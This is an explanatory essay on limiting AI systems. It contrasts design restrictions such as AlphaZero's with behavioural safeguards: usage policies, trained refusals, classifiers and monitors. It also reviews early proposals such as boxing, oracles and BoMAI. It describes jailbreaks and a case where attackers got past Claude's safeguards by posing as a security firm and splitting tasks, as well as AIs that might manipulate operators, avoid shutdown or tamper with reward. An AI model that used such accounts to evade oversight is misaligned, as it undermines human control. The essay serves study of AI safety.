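# Usage policies, refusals and classifiers in place of limits built into AI systems

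## Two ways to limit an AI system: by design and by behaviour

Developers can limit an AI system by building it without an ability, or by building it with the ability and then trying to stop its use. The first method is a design restriction, a limit on what the system can compute, know or reach that comes from how it is built. A chess program, for example, cannot write malware. The second method uses behavioural safeguards. A present-day commercial assistant is able to write malware but declines when a user asks. Behavioural safeguards include the developer's rules for customers, the model's trained habit of declining, and separate programs that screen requests and answers.

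Early writers on AI safety hoped to limit AI systems largely by design. One of their proposals was task-directed AGI, an advanced AI that would carry out human orders of limited scope and have only the powers those orders need. Commercial developers instead built general models and limited them mostly by behaviour.

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero is very strongly restricted by its design. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes in a board position, encoded as a stack of 8-by-8 grids, and returns an estimate of the game's outcome and a probability for each of 4,672 possible moves (64 squares from which to pick up a piece, times 73 ways of moving it). The program then sets the probability of every illegal move to zero. Nobody can type a request for malware into this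 network, and it has no output in which malware could appear. This restriction applies to the trained network but not to the learning algorithm, which also learned shogi and Go, with a separate network for each game.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a general model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them. In one set of tests, Astra had to write proof-of-concept exploits, small programs that show an attacker could use a flaw. It completed 2.4% of these tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the form of access that OpenAI reserves for vetted defenders, so the lower figure does not measure what the model can do.

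### Where the abilities come from

Developers make a general language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to get better at predicting what comes next. Predicting chemistry papers and source code well takes some chemistry and programming, so the model develops many abilities together, without anyone choosing each one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes the result as a model with broad capabilities and no built-in safety protocols.

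Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers train the model to match examples of good answers, including some that decline the request. They also have people, or other AI systems working from written principles, compare the model's answers, and they use reinforcement learning to make the preferred kind more likely. Refusal here means the tendency, learned at this stage, to decline certain requests. According to the Forum, current safety training changes the model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capabilities. Further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens of them, can undo the safety training.

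Training that adds ability and training that shapes behaviour are not as separate as this suggests. OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning to teach its models to reason at length, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes, which surely adds ability as well as changing how they behave. But the distinction holds for safety training, which makes a model inclined to behave in certain ways and removes little of its ability.

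### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks Astra to turn a newly found browser flaw into a working exploit. The user's account affects the answer even before the model reads the request. The account comes with a usage policy, which is the developer's set of contractual rules on what customers may do with the model. The developer enforces these rules through customers' accounts. OpenAI's policies prohibit malicious activity in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The account also affects how strict the other safeguards are. A verified defender gets more latitude. If OpenAI has assessed an account as higher risk, the model refuses most dual-use cyber requests (those that serve both legitimate and harmful ends) that it would ordinarily help with.

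A classifier then labels the request or answer as allowed or blocked. The classifier is either a separate, usually smaller model or a simple probe. OpenAI scans conversations in two tiers. A fast topical classifier checks only whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If so, the content goes to a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. It identifies where the response falls in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

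Astra itself also reads the request, reasons about it, and either answers or declines. If it starts to answer, another kind of classifier may, in higher-risk cases, monitor the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes. When their pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text before it reaches the user and runs a separate check. Depending on the result, the text resumes or stops permanently.

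Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have largely merged input screening and output screening. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, started from a system with one classifier for the prompt and another that checked only the answer. Because an answer can look innocent without the question, they replaced the prompt classifier with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then keeps checking the answer, a batch of tokens at a time, together with the prompt. This uses more computing power, and they made up for it with a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier checks all the traffic and passes on only what looks suspicious, about a tenth of it in one version. In the final version, this first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reuses activations the main model computes anyway.

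Developers also differ in what they do with a flagged request. OpenAI's monitor blocks the response. Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 in June 2026 with a fallback in which a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged request and the user gets a notice. This makes a false positive, a harmless request that a safeguard blocks or diverts, less disruptive for the user.

The last stage comes after the conversation. An account that triggers OpenAI's monitors often or seriously enough can go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. The consequences range from extra monitoring to a ban. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar capability for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests, which a check on one exchange at a time would miss.

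### Directing, limiting and opposing

Usage policies, refusals and classifiers treat the user as the possible wrongdoer. Early safety writers worried more about the AI, and they sorted safety measures accordingly. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three approaches. It appeared on Arbital, an online reference site that carried much of his writing on alignment. Directing an AI means getting it to want the right thing in some domain. Limiting it means making sure it does not think or act in domains where its aims are not yet right. Opposing it means trying to stop it from succeeding at the wrong thing, on the assumption that it would do wrong if it had the power.

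He illustrates the three categories with Internet access. A directed AI with a full connection uses it to do good. A limited AI that suddenly gets a connection does nothing with it, because its programmers have not cleared it to think about that domain. Opposing an AI means keeping it off the network, putting its processors in a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), and hoping it finds no other way out. He allows for a fourth category, stabilising, which covers ordinary engineering soundness such as code without memory leaks.

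Yudkowsky ranked opposition last, and Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* explains why. If an AI is searching for a way onto the Internet, a barrier works only if the search fails. The designers must have foreseen every route, even though the AI may be better at finding routes than they are. Even if they succeeded, they could hardly be confident of it. Opposing measures are therefore fallbacks, like the containment shell of a nuclear power plant, which engineers build although they never intend the core to melt down.

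The same page acknowledges a serious difficulty with limiting. The best explanation of the world around an AI includes the AI's own off-switch, so a system that searches generally for good explanations will tend to form the idea of an off-switch. Preventing such a system from thinking about a particular domain is an open problem. AlphaZero does not have this problem because it models only a chessboard.

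A chess network is thus an almost pure case of limitation, but other design restrictions fit that category less well. Although keeping a system offline restricts its reach by design, it counts as opposition under Yudkowsky's scheme because it doesn't change what the AI would do with a connection.

Refusals are closest to directing, because developers train the model itself to make the right choice. But a habit of declining certain requests falls well short of wanting the right outcome, and if rewording a request turns a refusal into an answer, it is doubtful that the training instilled much of that want. Refusals are not a form of limitation either, because the model has to understand a request for malware to refuse it, so it is already computing in that domain.

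A classifier works against an opponent, usually a human one. Yudkowsky's argument is about an AI whose own search is hostile, whereas a misuse classifier mostly deals with a hostile user and a compliant model. The argument still seems to apply, because motivated people also run open-ended searches, and OpenAI grants that some universal jailbreaks will likely exist for any model of this kind. The comparison with a containment shell fits misuse classifiers less well, because attackers test them every day. It better fits OpenAI's misalignment monitor, which checks an agent's reasoning and actions for steps the user did not authorise. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it wants future models to be aligned well enough never to trigger the monitor.

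Usage policies fall outside the scheme because they act on the user, through a contract and the threat of losing an account. They do not change the AI's computations or goals.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts safeguards by technique into capability limitation, behavioural alignment, detection and intervention, and access control. The first three roughly match Yudkowsky's categories of limiting, directing and opposing. Access control includes rules about who may use a model, as well as sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what the model can reach. Yudkowsky's scheme would count only the sandboxes as opposing. He also ranks his categories, whereas the Forum presents its own as complementary layers from which a developer chooses according to the threat.

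### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The word makes sense only for behavioural safeguards, since it presupposes that the model still has the ability being restricted. Usage varies slightly. OpenAI, when it tests the model alone with classifiers off, uses the term for prompts that defeat refusal training. Cunningham and colleagues use it for prompts that get past the safeguards as a whole, so a prompt that defeats refusal training but is stopped by a classifier is a jailbreak only in the first sense.

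A universal jailbreak is one technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful requests. Developers worry about these more than about single bad answers. OpenAI, for example, expects that an attacker seeking biological weapons would need repeated, tailored help across many steps, so one answer that slips through does limited harm, while a universal jailbreak could give the attacker help at every step.

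The threshold for calling a jailbreak universal is a convention, and it varies. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares how well leading models withstand jailbreaks, requires a success rate above 75% in at least one area of misuse. Cunningham and colleagues define the term as success on a majority of target questions in a domain, but they apply stricter thresholds in their tests. They gave paid attackers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and counted an answer if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Against the older classifier system, the attackers found 13 techniques that worked on more than five questions, but only four of those worked on all eight. Readers can therefore learn little from a report that testers found no universal jailbreak unless they know which threshold was used.

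### Four questions to ask of any limit

Some limits leave an AI system without an ability, while others only block its output. AlphaZero has no ability to write malware, whereas Astra does and has safeguards meant to keep the results from reaching most users. The difference matters most when a safeguard fails, because the ability behind it is then available at full strength or close to it.

Limits differ in which inputs they cover. AlphaZero's exclusion holds for every position anyone could feed it, while a trained refusal holds for requests sufficiently like those in training, and nobody can say exactly where that region ends. Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Coverage can also have gaps for more mundane reasons. OpenAI does not run its misalignment monitor on one of the interfaces programmers use to access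 Astra, because the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there.

A limit on an AI system may need to hold against the user, someone who has the weights, or the model itself. Someone who has the weights is much harder to restrict than a user, since they can run the model without an account or classifiers and can train the refusals away. AlphaZero's weights would not help them in this way, because they would have to build the missing ability from scratch. OpenAI plans for two routes to serious cyber harm: a malicious person using Astra, and Astra taking unauthorised action with no malicious person involved. A safeguard against one may do nothing about the other; for example, a usage policy binds only the customer.

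Anyone can check AlphaZero's limits by looking at its list of possible outputs. The evidence for behavioural safeguards comes mostly from testing, and the results depend heavily on who attacks and what they attack. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of one set of high-risk biology jailbreaks, yet the *AI Security Leaderboard* found no universal jailbreak for it. These results are compatible because the 5.8% comes from a test run with the classifiers off, using prompts that OpenAI's attacking models had designed to beat earlier GPT models.

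The aviation and nuclear power industries go beyond test scores by using safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats such arguments as an aspiration. The company doubts that they can easily be made as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings unplanned behaviour.

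## What restrictions built into the design were meant to guarantee

Early safety writers proposed most of these restrictions for task-directed AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can take on more or less any problem). Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a system that follows a series of human orders, each limited enough in scope that a bounded amount of effort completes it and further effort gains nothing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie and contrasts it with a sovereign, an AI that pursues long-term goals in the world on its own.

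Arbital gives several reasons why a genie might be easier to make safe. If it notices that an order is ambiguous, it can ask its users about it before or during the work. It needs only enough power to carry out its orders, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Its makers also have less to specify. Explaining "cure cancer" to an AI in a way that rules out killing the patients is hard, but probably easier than explaining everything people value. The page describes the gain as only a step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

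A task-directed AGI still has to be very capable, because its proponents wanted it for pivotal tasks, which are large enough to change the course of events for humanity. AlphaZero would satisfy nearly every restriction in this section, but it can only play board games. The hard part is finding a restriction that removes a danger and leaves enough ability for a pivotal task.

### "Don't run the search"

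Arbital treats an AI as a set of searches. An AI told to put a strawberry on a plate searches the strategies it can imagine for one that ends with a strawberry on the plate. Some searches are dangerous to run at all, such as a search for ways around the operators. Designers who direct an AI try to make every search return an acceptable answer, but Yudkowsky's rule for a limited AI, in *Limited AGI*, is "don't run the search".

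The two rules require designers to know different things. They can trust the answer only if they know that the AI's goals are right in every situation it will meet, including ones they never imagined. To trust that a search never runs, they need to know only which computations the system performs. If the system never performs the dangerous computation, it doesn't matter how good the AI would have been at it, whereas it does matter when the search runs behind a barrier.

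Designers who leave out a dangerous search may still get it as part of a useful one. A machine can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, so a sufficiently intelligent search for ways to fetch coffee will by default include a search for ways to avoid being switched off. Arbital calls preventing this a major open problem, and most of the difficulties below are versions of it.

### The restrictions and what each one needs

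Bounding an AI's task is meant to remove its reason for endless effort and ever more resources. Yudkowsky (2016) describes an AI told to paint all the cars on Earth pink in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*. The AI might go on to fill the universe with tiny pink cars, or paint everything in sight in case some of it counts as a car.

An AI system can keep working on a goal even if the goal has an end point. Yudkowsky later gave the example of an enchanted broom ordered to fill a cauldron, in a list of principles he wrote for a piece of fiction, reposted as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if not, and is 99.9% sure it is full. Its expected score is 0.999. More water, more checking or more brooms might raise that to 0.9999, and a system that maximises its expected score will spend any amount of effort on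 the difference.

Yudkowsky wanted an AI to stop when a result is good enough, which he calls mild optimisation. The AI's own choices must not undo this limit. If an AI told to fill a cauldron accepts any adequate plan, it might build a second AI that fills the cauldron but optimises without limit. He also wanted low impact, meaning few side effects. But an AI told to paint cars pink with as little impact as possible might freeze everything within reach, or alter people's brains so that nobody noticed the new colour. In 2016 he listed both mild optimisation and low impact as open problems.

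Arbital's *Oracle* defines an oracle as a genie that only answers questions. This restriction prevents the system from acting directly on the world, but people act on its answers, so it protects them only if the system doesn't choose answers for their effect on the reader. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012) reviewed ways of controlling an oracle and found considerable challenges even in this narrow approach, including the risk that the oracle would exploit its users' psychological weaknesses. The paper cautiously concluded that oracles are probably safer than AIs that are free to act. Yudkowsky was more doubtful. According to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the debate, he argued informally that every oracle would be agent-like and have its own goals. If he is right, the restriction limits the oracle's output but doesn't stop it from running dangerous searches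 to find its answers.

An AI that rewrites itself might become something its makers no longer understand, and might lose its other restrictions. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes an AI that does not modify itself and instead gets its power from running algorithms people understand on a very large computing cluster, while staff continuously monitor which problems it is working on.

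Such a project gives up whatever self-improvement would have added. Nobody knew how much that was, or whether the project would therefore reach a pivotal level before less careful rivals. Leaving out a self-modification feature is also not enough. People cannot rewire their brains to do arithmetic differently, so they built calculators. An AI that would prefer to think in another way could likewise build tools or other programs that do so. Present-day language models satisfy about half of this restriction, since their developers know the training algorithm but only partly understand what the trained network computes.

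**No detailed models of minds.** Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that may understand materials and technology in depth but may model minds only in a few approved, simple ways. An AI that cannot model its programmers in detail will have trouble deceiving or manipulating them. It also cannot commit what Arbital calls mindcrime, which is simulating people so faithfully that the simulations are conscious and can be harmed. The restriction should also make self-improvement harder and keep the AI from reasoning about distant hostile superintelligences that might try to influence it.

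To enforce a limit on modelling humans, designers would need a reliable way to tell when an AI is doing so, including when it models anything humans partly affect, which on Earth is a great deal. They would also need a class of human models that are certainly not conscious but still good enough to work with. And they would give up the most obvious way of explaining a task, which is to let the AI understand what its users mean. Language models are close to the opposite of this design, because they are trained to predict what people write, and doing that well requires some model of those people.

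**Whitelisted domains.** Yudkowsky's fictional list also includes "domaining", which means the AI works out only what it needs for its task and mostly thinks within one subject at a time. An AI designing a tool to move molecules shouldn't draw on its model of the operators. He explains in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* that he meant the list for a "Bounded Thing" with a single task or class of tasks.

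The whitelist names the permitted subjects and excludes all others, so the designers don't have to foresee every dangerous subject, as they would with a list of forbidden ones. They still need subjects with firm boundaries, which is difficult because everything in the real world is connected. Any good explanation of the AI's surroundings, for example, includes the off-switch. Arbital discusses having people approve each new subject. This might work acceptably if nothing ever got around the list, but it would require constant vigilance, and an AI that proposed a new subject every second would overwhelm the staff.

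**Boxing** means running an AI on isolated computers with very few channels to the outside. This removes the AI's means of acting and, unlike the other restrictions, assumes nothing about its goals or thoughts. Arbital's *Boxed AI* says the central difficulty is that the remaining channel must carry information valuable enough to be pivotal but useless for manipulating the operators. A box that reported only whether a given mathematical statement has a proof might be safe, but nobody knows how to use such reports to save the world.

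*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, extends the point to boxes with no leaks. Suppose the AI may talk to only one person, Alice, who uses its advice to build technology that no human could have invented. Alice will have to do many things she doesn't fully understand, and the AI then acts through her. The argument is strongest for inventions that nobody can check. Where people can verify the answer without trusting the AI, as with a formal proof, a boxed AI could be safe and still of some use.

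### A boxed agent with a proof

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proves a safety result for an agent that combines a box with a bounded goal. The agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), is a reinforcement learner, so it picks actions to get as much reward as it can. The standard worry is that a very capable agent of this kind would get the most reward by taking control of its own reward and neutralising anyone who might interfere.

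BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types text back along with a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, and BoMAI maximises its expected total reward for the current episode only. No information leaves the room while the door is shut. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step gets zero reward. BoMAI's rewards for the episode are therefore fixed before its text can affect the outside world, so gaining power there would not increase them.

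BoMAI has to learn how its surroundings work. It starts with a huge collection of world-models, which are programs that predict what the operator will type and what reward will follow, and each has a prior weight. BoMAI updates these weights by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and plans each episode using only the most probable model. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead. The probability of this is proportional to the information BoMAI expects to gain from watching the mentor, up to a maximum of 1.

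The first assumption is that the collection includes the true model of the world, and that a similar collection of possible mentors includes the real one. From this the three researchers proved that the chance of calling in the mentor shrinks towards zero (the expected sum of the squares of this chance over all episodes is finite). They also proved that, in the long run, BoMAI's expected reward per episode is at least as high as the mentor's.

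Safety takes more work to guarantee because the agent could be wrong about where reward comes from. In one world-model, the reward is the number the operator enters, while in another it is the number stored in a certain memory cell of the computer. The two models make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with that cell. But an agent that plans with the memory-cell model might trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts a process that would change the cell. Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if its reward does not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode cause.

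The design favoured benign models by penalising memory use. A world-model may use unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ cells during an episode, and its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.01, a model that needs ten extra cells starts with 10^20 times less weight than an otherwise equal model. A benign model can treat the outside world as frozen during an episode and update it afterwards, but the memory-cell model has to keep track of the outside world as well as the room. The second assumption is that every non-benign model above a certain accuracy likewise needs more memory than the true model.

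The proof is then short:

- With probability 1, the model BoMAI plans with eventually becomes as accurate as the second assumption requires.
- As β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually stops using models larger than the true one approaches 1.
- An accurate model that is no larger than the true one must be benign, by the second assumption.

So the probability that BoMAI uses only benign models from some episode onwards approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

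The theorem does not specify when that episode occurs. For the period before it, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument that the agent should learn early that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. Their evidence for the second assumption is that the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments, which falls far short of showing that the assumption holds for models of the whole world. The result also does not cover whether BoMAI's answers are true, because the agent has an incentive to convince the operator, and being correct helps only as far as the operator can recognise it.

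Nobody could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternative worlds. Its designers call it "wildly intractable" and hoped that future developers could carry its safety features over to a practical system. That would be difficult with a commercial language model, which has no explicit list of world-models to penalize for memory use. The room would be even harder to carry over, because customers receive a model's answers immediately and act on them while the service keeps running, and many give the model tools that act directly on the outside world.

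### Many narrow services

K. Eric Drexler, known for early work on nanotechnology, doubted that anyone needed a single general agent. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed Comprehensive AI Services, a model in which many systems each perform bounded tasks and general ability belongs to the collection as a whole. One of the services is developing new services, so the collection can grow to cover nearly everything people want done.

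Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system takes in a text, produces a translation, and is then finished with the task. Knowledge of psychology, history or chemistry would make it better, and he saw no danger in giving it superhuman knowledge of such subjects. He argued that if developers optimise the system for quality and efficiency, it will use all its computation for translating and none for planning for the future. He also separated the development of AI systems from their use. A translation system doesn't need the machinery that builds AI systems, and developers can thoroughly test a stable, single-purpose product before release.

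This avoids the hardest part of whitelisting, because it restricts how a system uses its knowledge without restricting the knowledge itself. The protection is therefore weaker than AlphaZero's. If a translation model has expert knowledge of chemistry, only its training keeps it from using that knowledge for other purposes, and somebody with access to the weights might be able to retrain it.

Drexler thought general agents would offer no compelling value beyond what services could provide. Commercial developers found much value in generality, though of a kind he partly anticipated. They sell one model that translates, writes code and answers chemistry questions, and customers use instructions to narrow what it does.

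### Two objections from the time

Yudkowsky argued that the main obstacle to limiting an AGI is that abilities in particular domains often come from more general ones. An AGI has no separate handmade modules for thinking about cars and planes, so its builders cannot set the two abilities at different strengths. To know which limits are feasible, designers need to know which of the system's abilities can be separated. Many people had suggested curbing an AI's ambitions by leaving out "drive" or "emotion". Yudkowsky presumed that they were not thinking of the standard theoretical agent, which chooses whatever action it expects to serve its goals best. He added that more power and intelligence help with almost any goal, so designers would have to suppress the AI's pursuit of them in many places at once.

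His view has largely held for language models, because pretraining has no separate control for how much chemistry a model learns. Developers can try to create a boundary by filtering a subject out of the training data, but the general method does not supply one.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop training from human feedback, objected on other grounds. Commenting on the behaviorist genie at Arbital, he wrote that it would be shocking if people accepted "such a massive efficacy hit for the sake of safety". He thought they would do so only if every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed, and only if the world was very well coordinated or a well-coordinated group had taken it over. He also doubted the benefit, arguing that if an AI is safe only as long as it doesn't think about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause harm in some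 other way.

He made a similar case against task-directed AGI as a whole in a long exchange below Arbital's main page on the subject. He compared a genie that consults a human at every important decision with one that usually predicts what the human would say and only occasionally asks. As long as the second genie's predictions were accurate, he argued, it would be as safe as the first and would avoid a human workload that would soon become impractical. The reply was that a cautious, low-impact genie could make a burrito without predicting what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making, and that building such a genie is plausibly much easier than getting an AI to predict human judgement in full.

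So the two sides disagreed mainly about how much of human judgement an AI could learn. Developers have since followed something closer to Christiano's approach, training models on people's comparisons of answers. For ordinary requests, this works well enough to support a large industry. That doesn't settle the dispute, which was about AI systems capable enough to find plans that people would approve by mistake.

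Christiano's prediction about efficacy also looks right. Developers built general models and connected them to the Internet because, as *If Anyone Builds It* describes, an AI that can read email and browse the web earns more. But they never had the option of using a working behaviorist genie, so their choice is weak evidence about what they would have given up for a real guarantee.

Developers accept large losses of effectiveness when the losses are selective. GPT-6 Astra, for example, completes very few exploit-writing tasks under its ordinary safeguards but most of them for vetted defenders. A design restriction would have taken the ability away from the defenders too.

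### Danger from the AI and danger from its users

Nobody built these designs, which gives them an unfair advantage in comparisons with commercial safeguards. Refusals and classifiers have a long record of failures because millions of people use them and some attack them. The behaviorist genie has no such record, and BoMAI exists only as a theorem and a plan for a room. If someone had built them, the software would have had bugs, the whitelist would have had gaps, and an operator would eventually have left the door to BoMAI's room open.

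It is also unfair to judge the designs by how well they would stop misuse. They were meant for an AI whose own goals might be dangerous, whereas commercial safeguards are mainly there to stop people from using a compliant model to do harm. A task-directed AGI carries out orders, so it offers little protection against whoever gives them. Arbital calls this moral hazard and lists it as the design's obvious disadvantage. Users of a task-directed AGI are tempted to misuse it for as long as they have it, while the makers of a sovereign, an AGI that acts autonomously, are tempted mainly during development.

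BoMAI's operator could ask for the design of a pathogen, memorise it and walk out, and all the theorems about BoMAI would still hold. Cohen and colleagues say the operator is in the room because some tasks need a person to judge the answer, not as a safety measure. A behaviorist genie would be more open to this kind of misuse than many commercial models, because it would combine deep knowledge of materials and technology with a poor understanding of why someone might be asking.

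Restrictions on knowledge are the main exception. An AI that has never learned any virology, and cannot work it out, cannot use it to help someone build a weapon or to pursue goals of its own. Of the restrictions above, only whitelisted domains come close to this, and only if the people who approve the domains do not want the weapon themselves.

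## Usage policies and control of access

A usage policy relies on customers' promises, so few safeguards are less like a design restriction. OpenAI, the first company to sell access to a large general language model, initially limited its models by deciding who could have them, and then by approving each use. It began relying on customers' promises only later, when it published rules and looked for people who broke them.

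### From withholding a model to publishing rules

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but declined to release the full model. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It published a much smaller version, then a larger one in May, and shared the full model only with selected partners. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, so the delay was mainly meant to give people time to prepare.

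OpenAI released the full weights of GPT-2 in November 2019. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then, but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Once the weights were public, anyone could train the model this way without OpenAI's permission.

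OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. In June 2020 it began selling access through an API, an interface that lets customers' software send text to the model and get text back. The company had commercial reasons for this, but it also argued that an API was safer because the company could change or end access later (OpenAI, 2020). Customers needed approval to join, and each application they built had to pass a review before launch. Reviewers asked who would use the application, how open-ended it was and how the customer planned to handle misuse. They were most wary of applications that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt, and they considered an application safer if it limited topic, length and audience.

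Uses of GPT-3 were forbidden until somebody approved them, which is the closest that commercial practice came to the whitelisted domains of the early safety proposals. But the whitelist covered customers' products, which all used the same general model.

OpenAI ended the waiting list in November 2021. In its place, OpenAI (2021) stressed its content filter and a list of nine kinds of content, from hate to malware, that users must not knowingly generate. It banned adult content outright because its system couldn't reliably tell harmful from acceptable material. OpenAI still mentioned reviewing applications before launch, but it was unclear whether every project would get a review, according to ITPro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available*.

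A year later OpenAI opened ChatGPT to anyone who signed up. Its open-ended chat was the sort of product the 2020 reviewers had considered riskiest. In March 2023, OpenAI offered ChatGPT's model to developers in *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*. It also dropped the pre-launch review, crediting better automated monitoring. From then on, customers could build anything the rules didn't forbid, and OpenAI learned of violations afterwards, if at all.

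### How developers enforce the rules

Before a developer can enforce a rule, someone has to think of it and write it down. OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3 concentrated on political disinformation and malware. By March 2022 the company had stopped hundreds of people from misusing the model, many of whom were using it for purposes OpenAI had not expected to be common, such as spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. According to *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI took longer to act where it had no clear policy.

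OpenAI initially capped the length of the model's answers because it expected propagandists to want long articles. In a pilot study, the cap had little effect on violations, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts boosting misleading content were the bigger problem.

Many rules reach users through another company. A company whose app uses Claude for health, legal or financial questions has to tell users that AI is no substitute for a licensed professional. ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*, a summary of Anthropic's policy, notes that compliance depends on monitoring by Anthropic, not by a regulator.

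Staff can review conversations that the classifiers flag only if the developer keeps a record of them, and many business customers have zero data retention contracts, under which it keeps none. Anthropic at first barred these customers from its programme for security professionals. It now allows some exemptions and is preparing a system in which both flagged and unflagged data stay in cloud storage that the customer controls.

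Cloud resellers create a similar gap. Amazon's Bedrock service, which sells access to Claude, does not yet support human review of automated flags, so Anthropic largely withholds the security programme there. OpenAI also warns that it may limit its more permissive models on outside platforms, where it has less information about who is asking and why.

If reviewers conclude that a customer broke the rules, the developer can slow the account down, suspend it or close it. Closure is a severe penalty for a business built on the model, but only an inconvenience for someone using a throwaway email address. Anthropic also reports child sexual abuse material to the authorities. Deciding whether to report other suspected crimes takes more judgment, because a conversation may be research, fiction or the first step of a plan.

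### How misuse comes to light

Developers publish reports on the misuse they catch. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Anthropic discovered the operation after the thefts, then banned the accounts, built a classifier to recognise similar activity and passed technical details to the authorities.

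A larger case followed within weeks. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity, which it later attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities. It disclosed the campaign in November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*.

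The operators had told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests, and had split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic found them through a pattern across many requests, which takes time to form. Some delay therefore seems inherent in this kind of enforcement, at least against careful operators.

Nobody can calculate a detection rate from these reports, because the number of missed cases is unknown. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. A rise in that count could mean more misuse or better detection. The companies publishing the reports also have an interest in how dangerous, and how well guarded, their products appear. A Reuters story carried in Business Standard, *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, noted some scepticism about Anthropic's September 2026 announcement that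 it had found cases where its systems could have served biological weapons development.

### Checking who the user is

The spies' cover story was plausible because real security testers make many of the same requests. Somebody who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code may want to fix them or exploit them, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives this as the reason for looking at the person as well as the request. Under the programme, which began in February 2026, people who verify their identity meet fewer blocks on security work but must still follow the usage policy.

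In April OpenAI set out to extend the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added higher tiers with access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without the source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities.

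Anthropic launched its Cyber Verification Program the same month, alongside Claude Opus 4.7, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reported would block high-risk security requests from everyone else. The programme began with a single level of access. Since October 2026 it has had three, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

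| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

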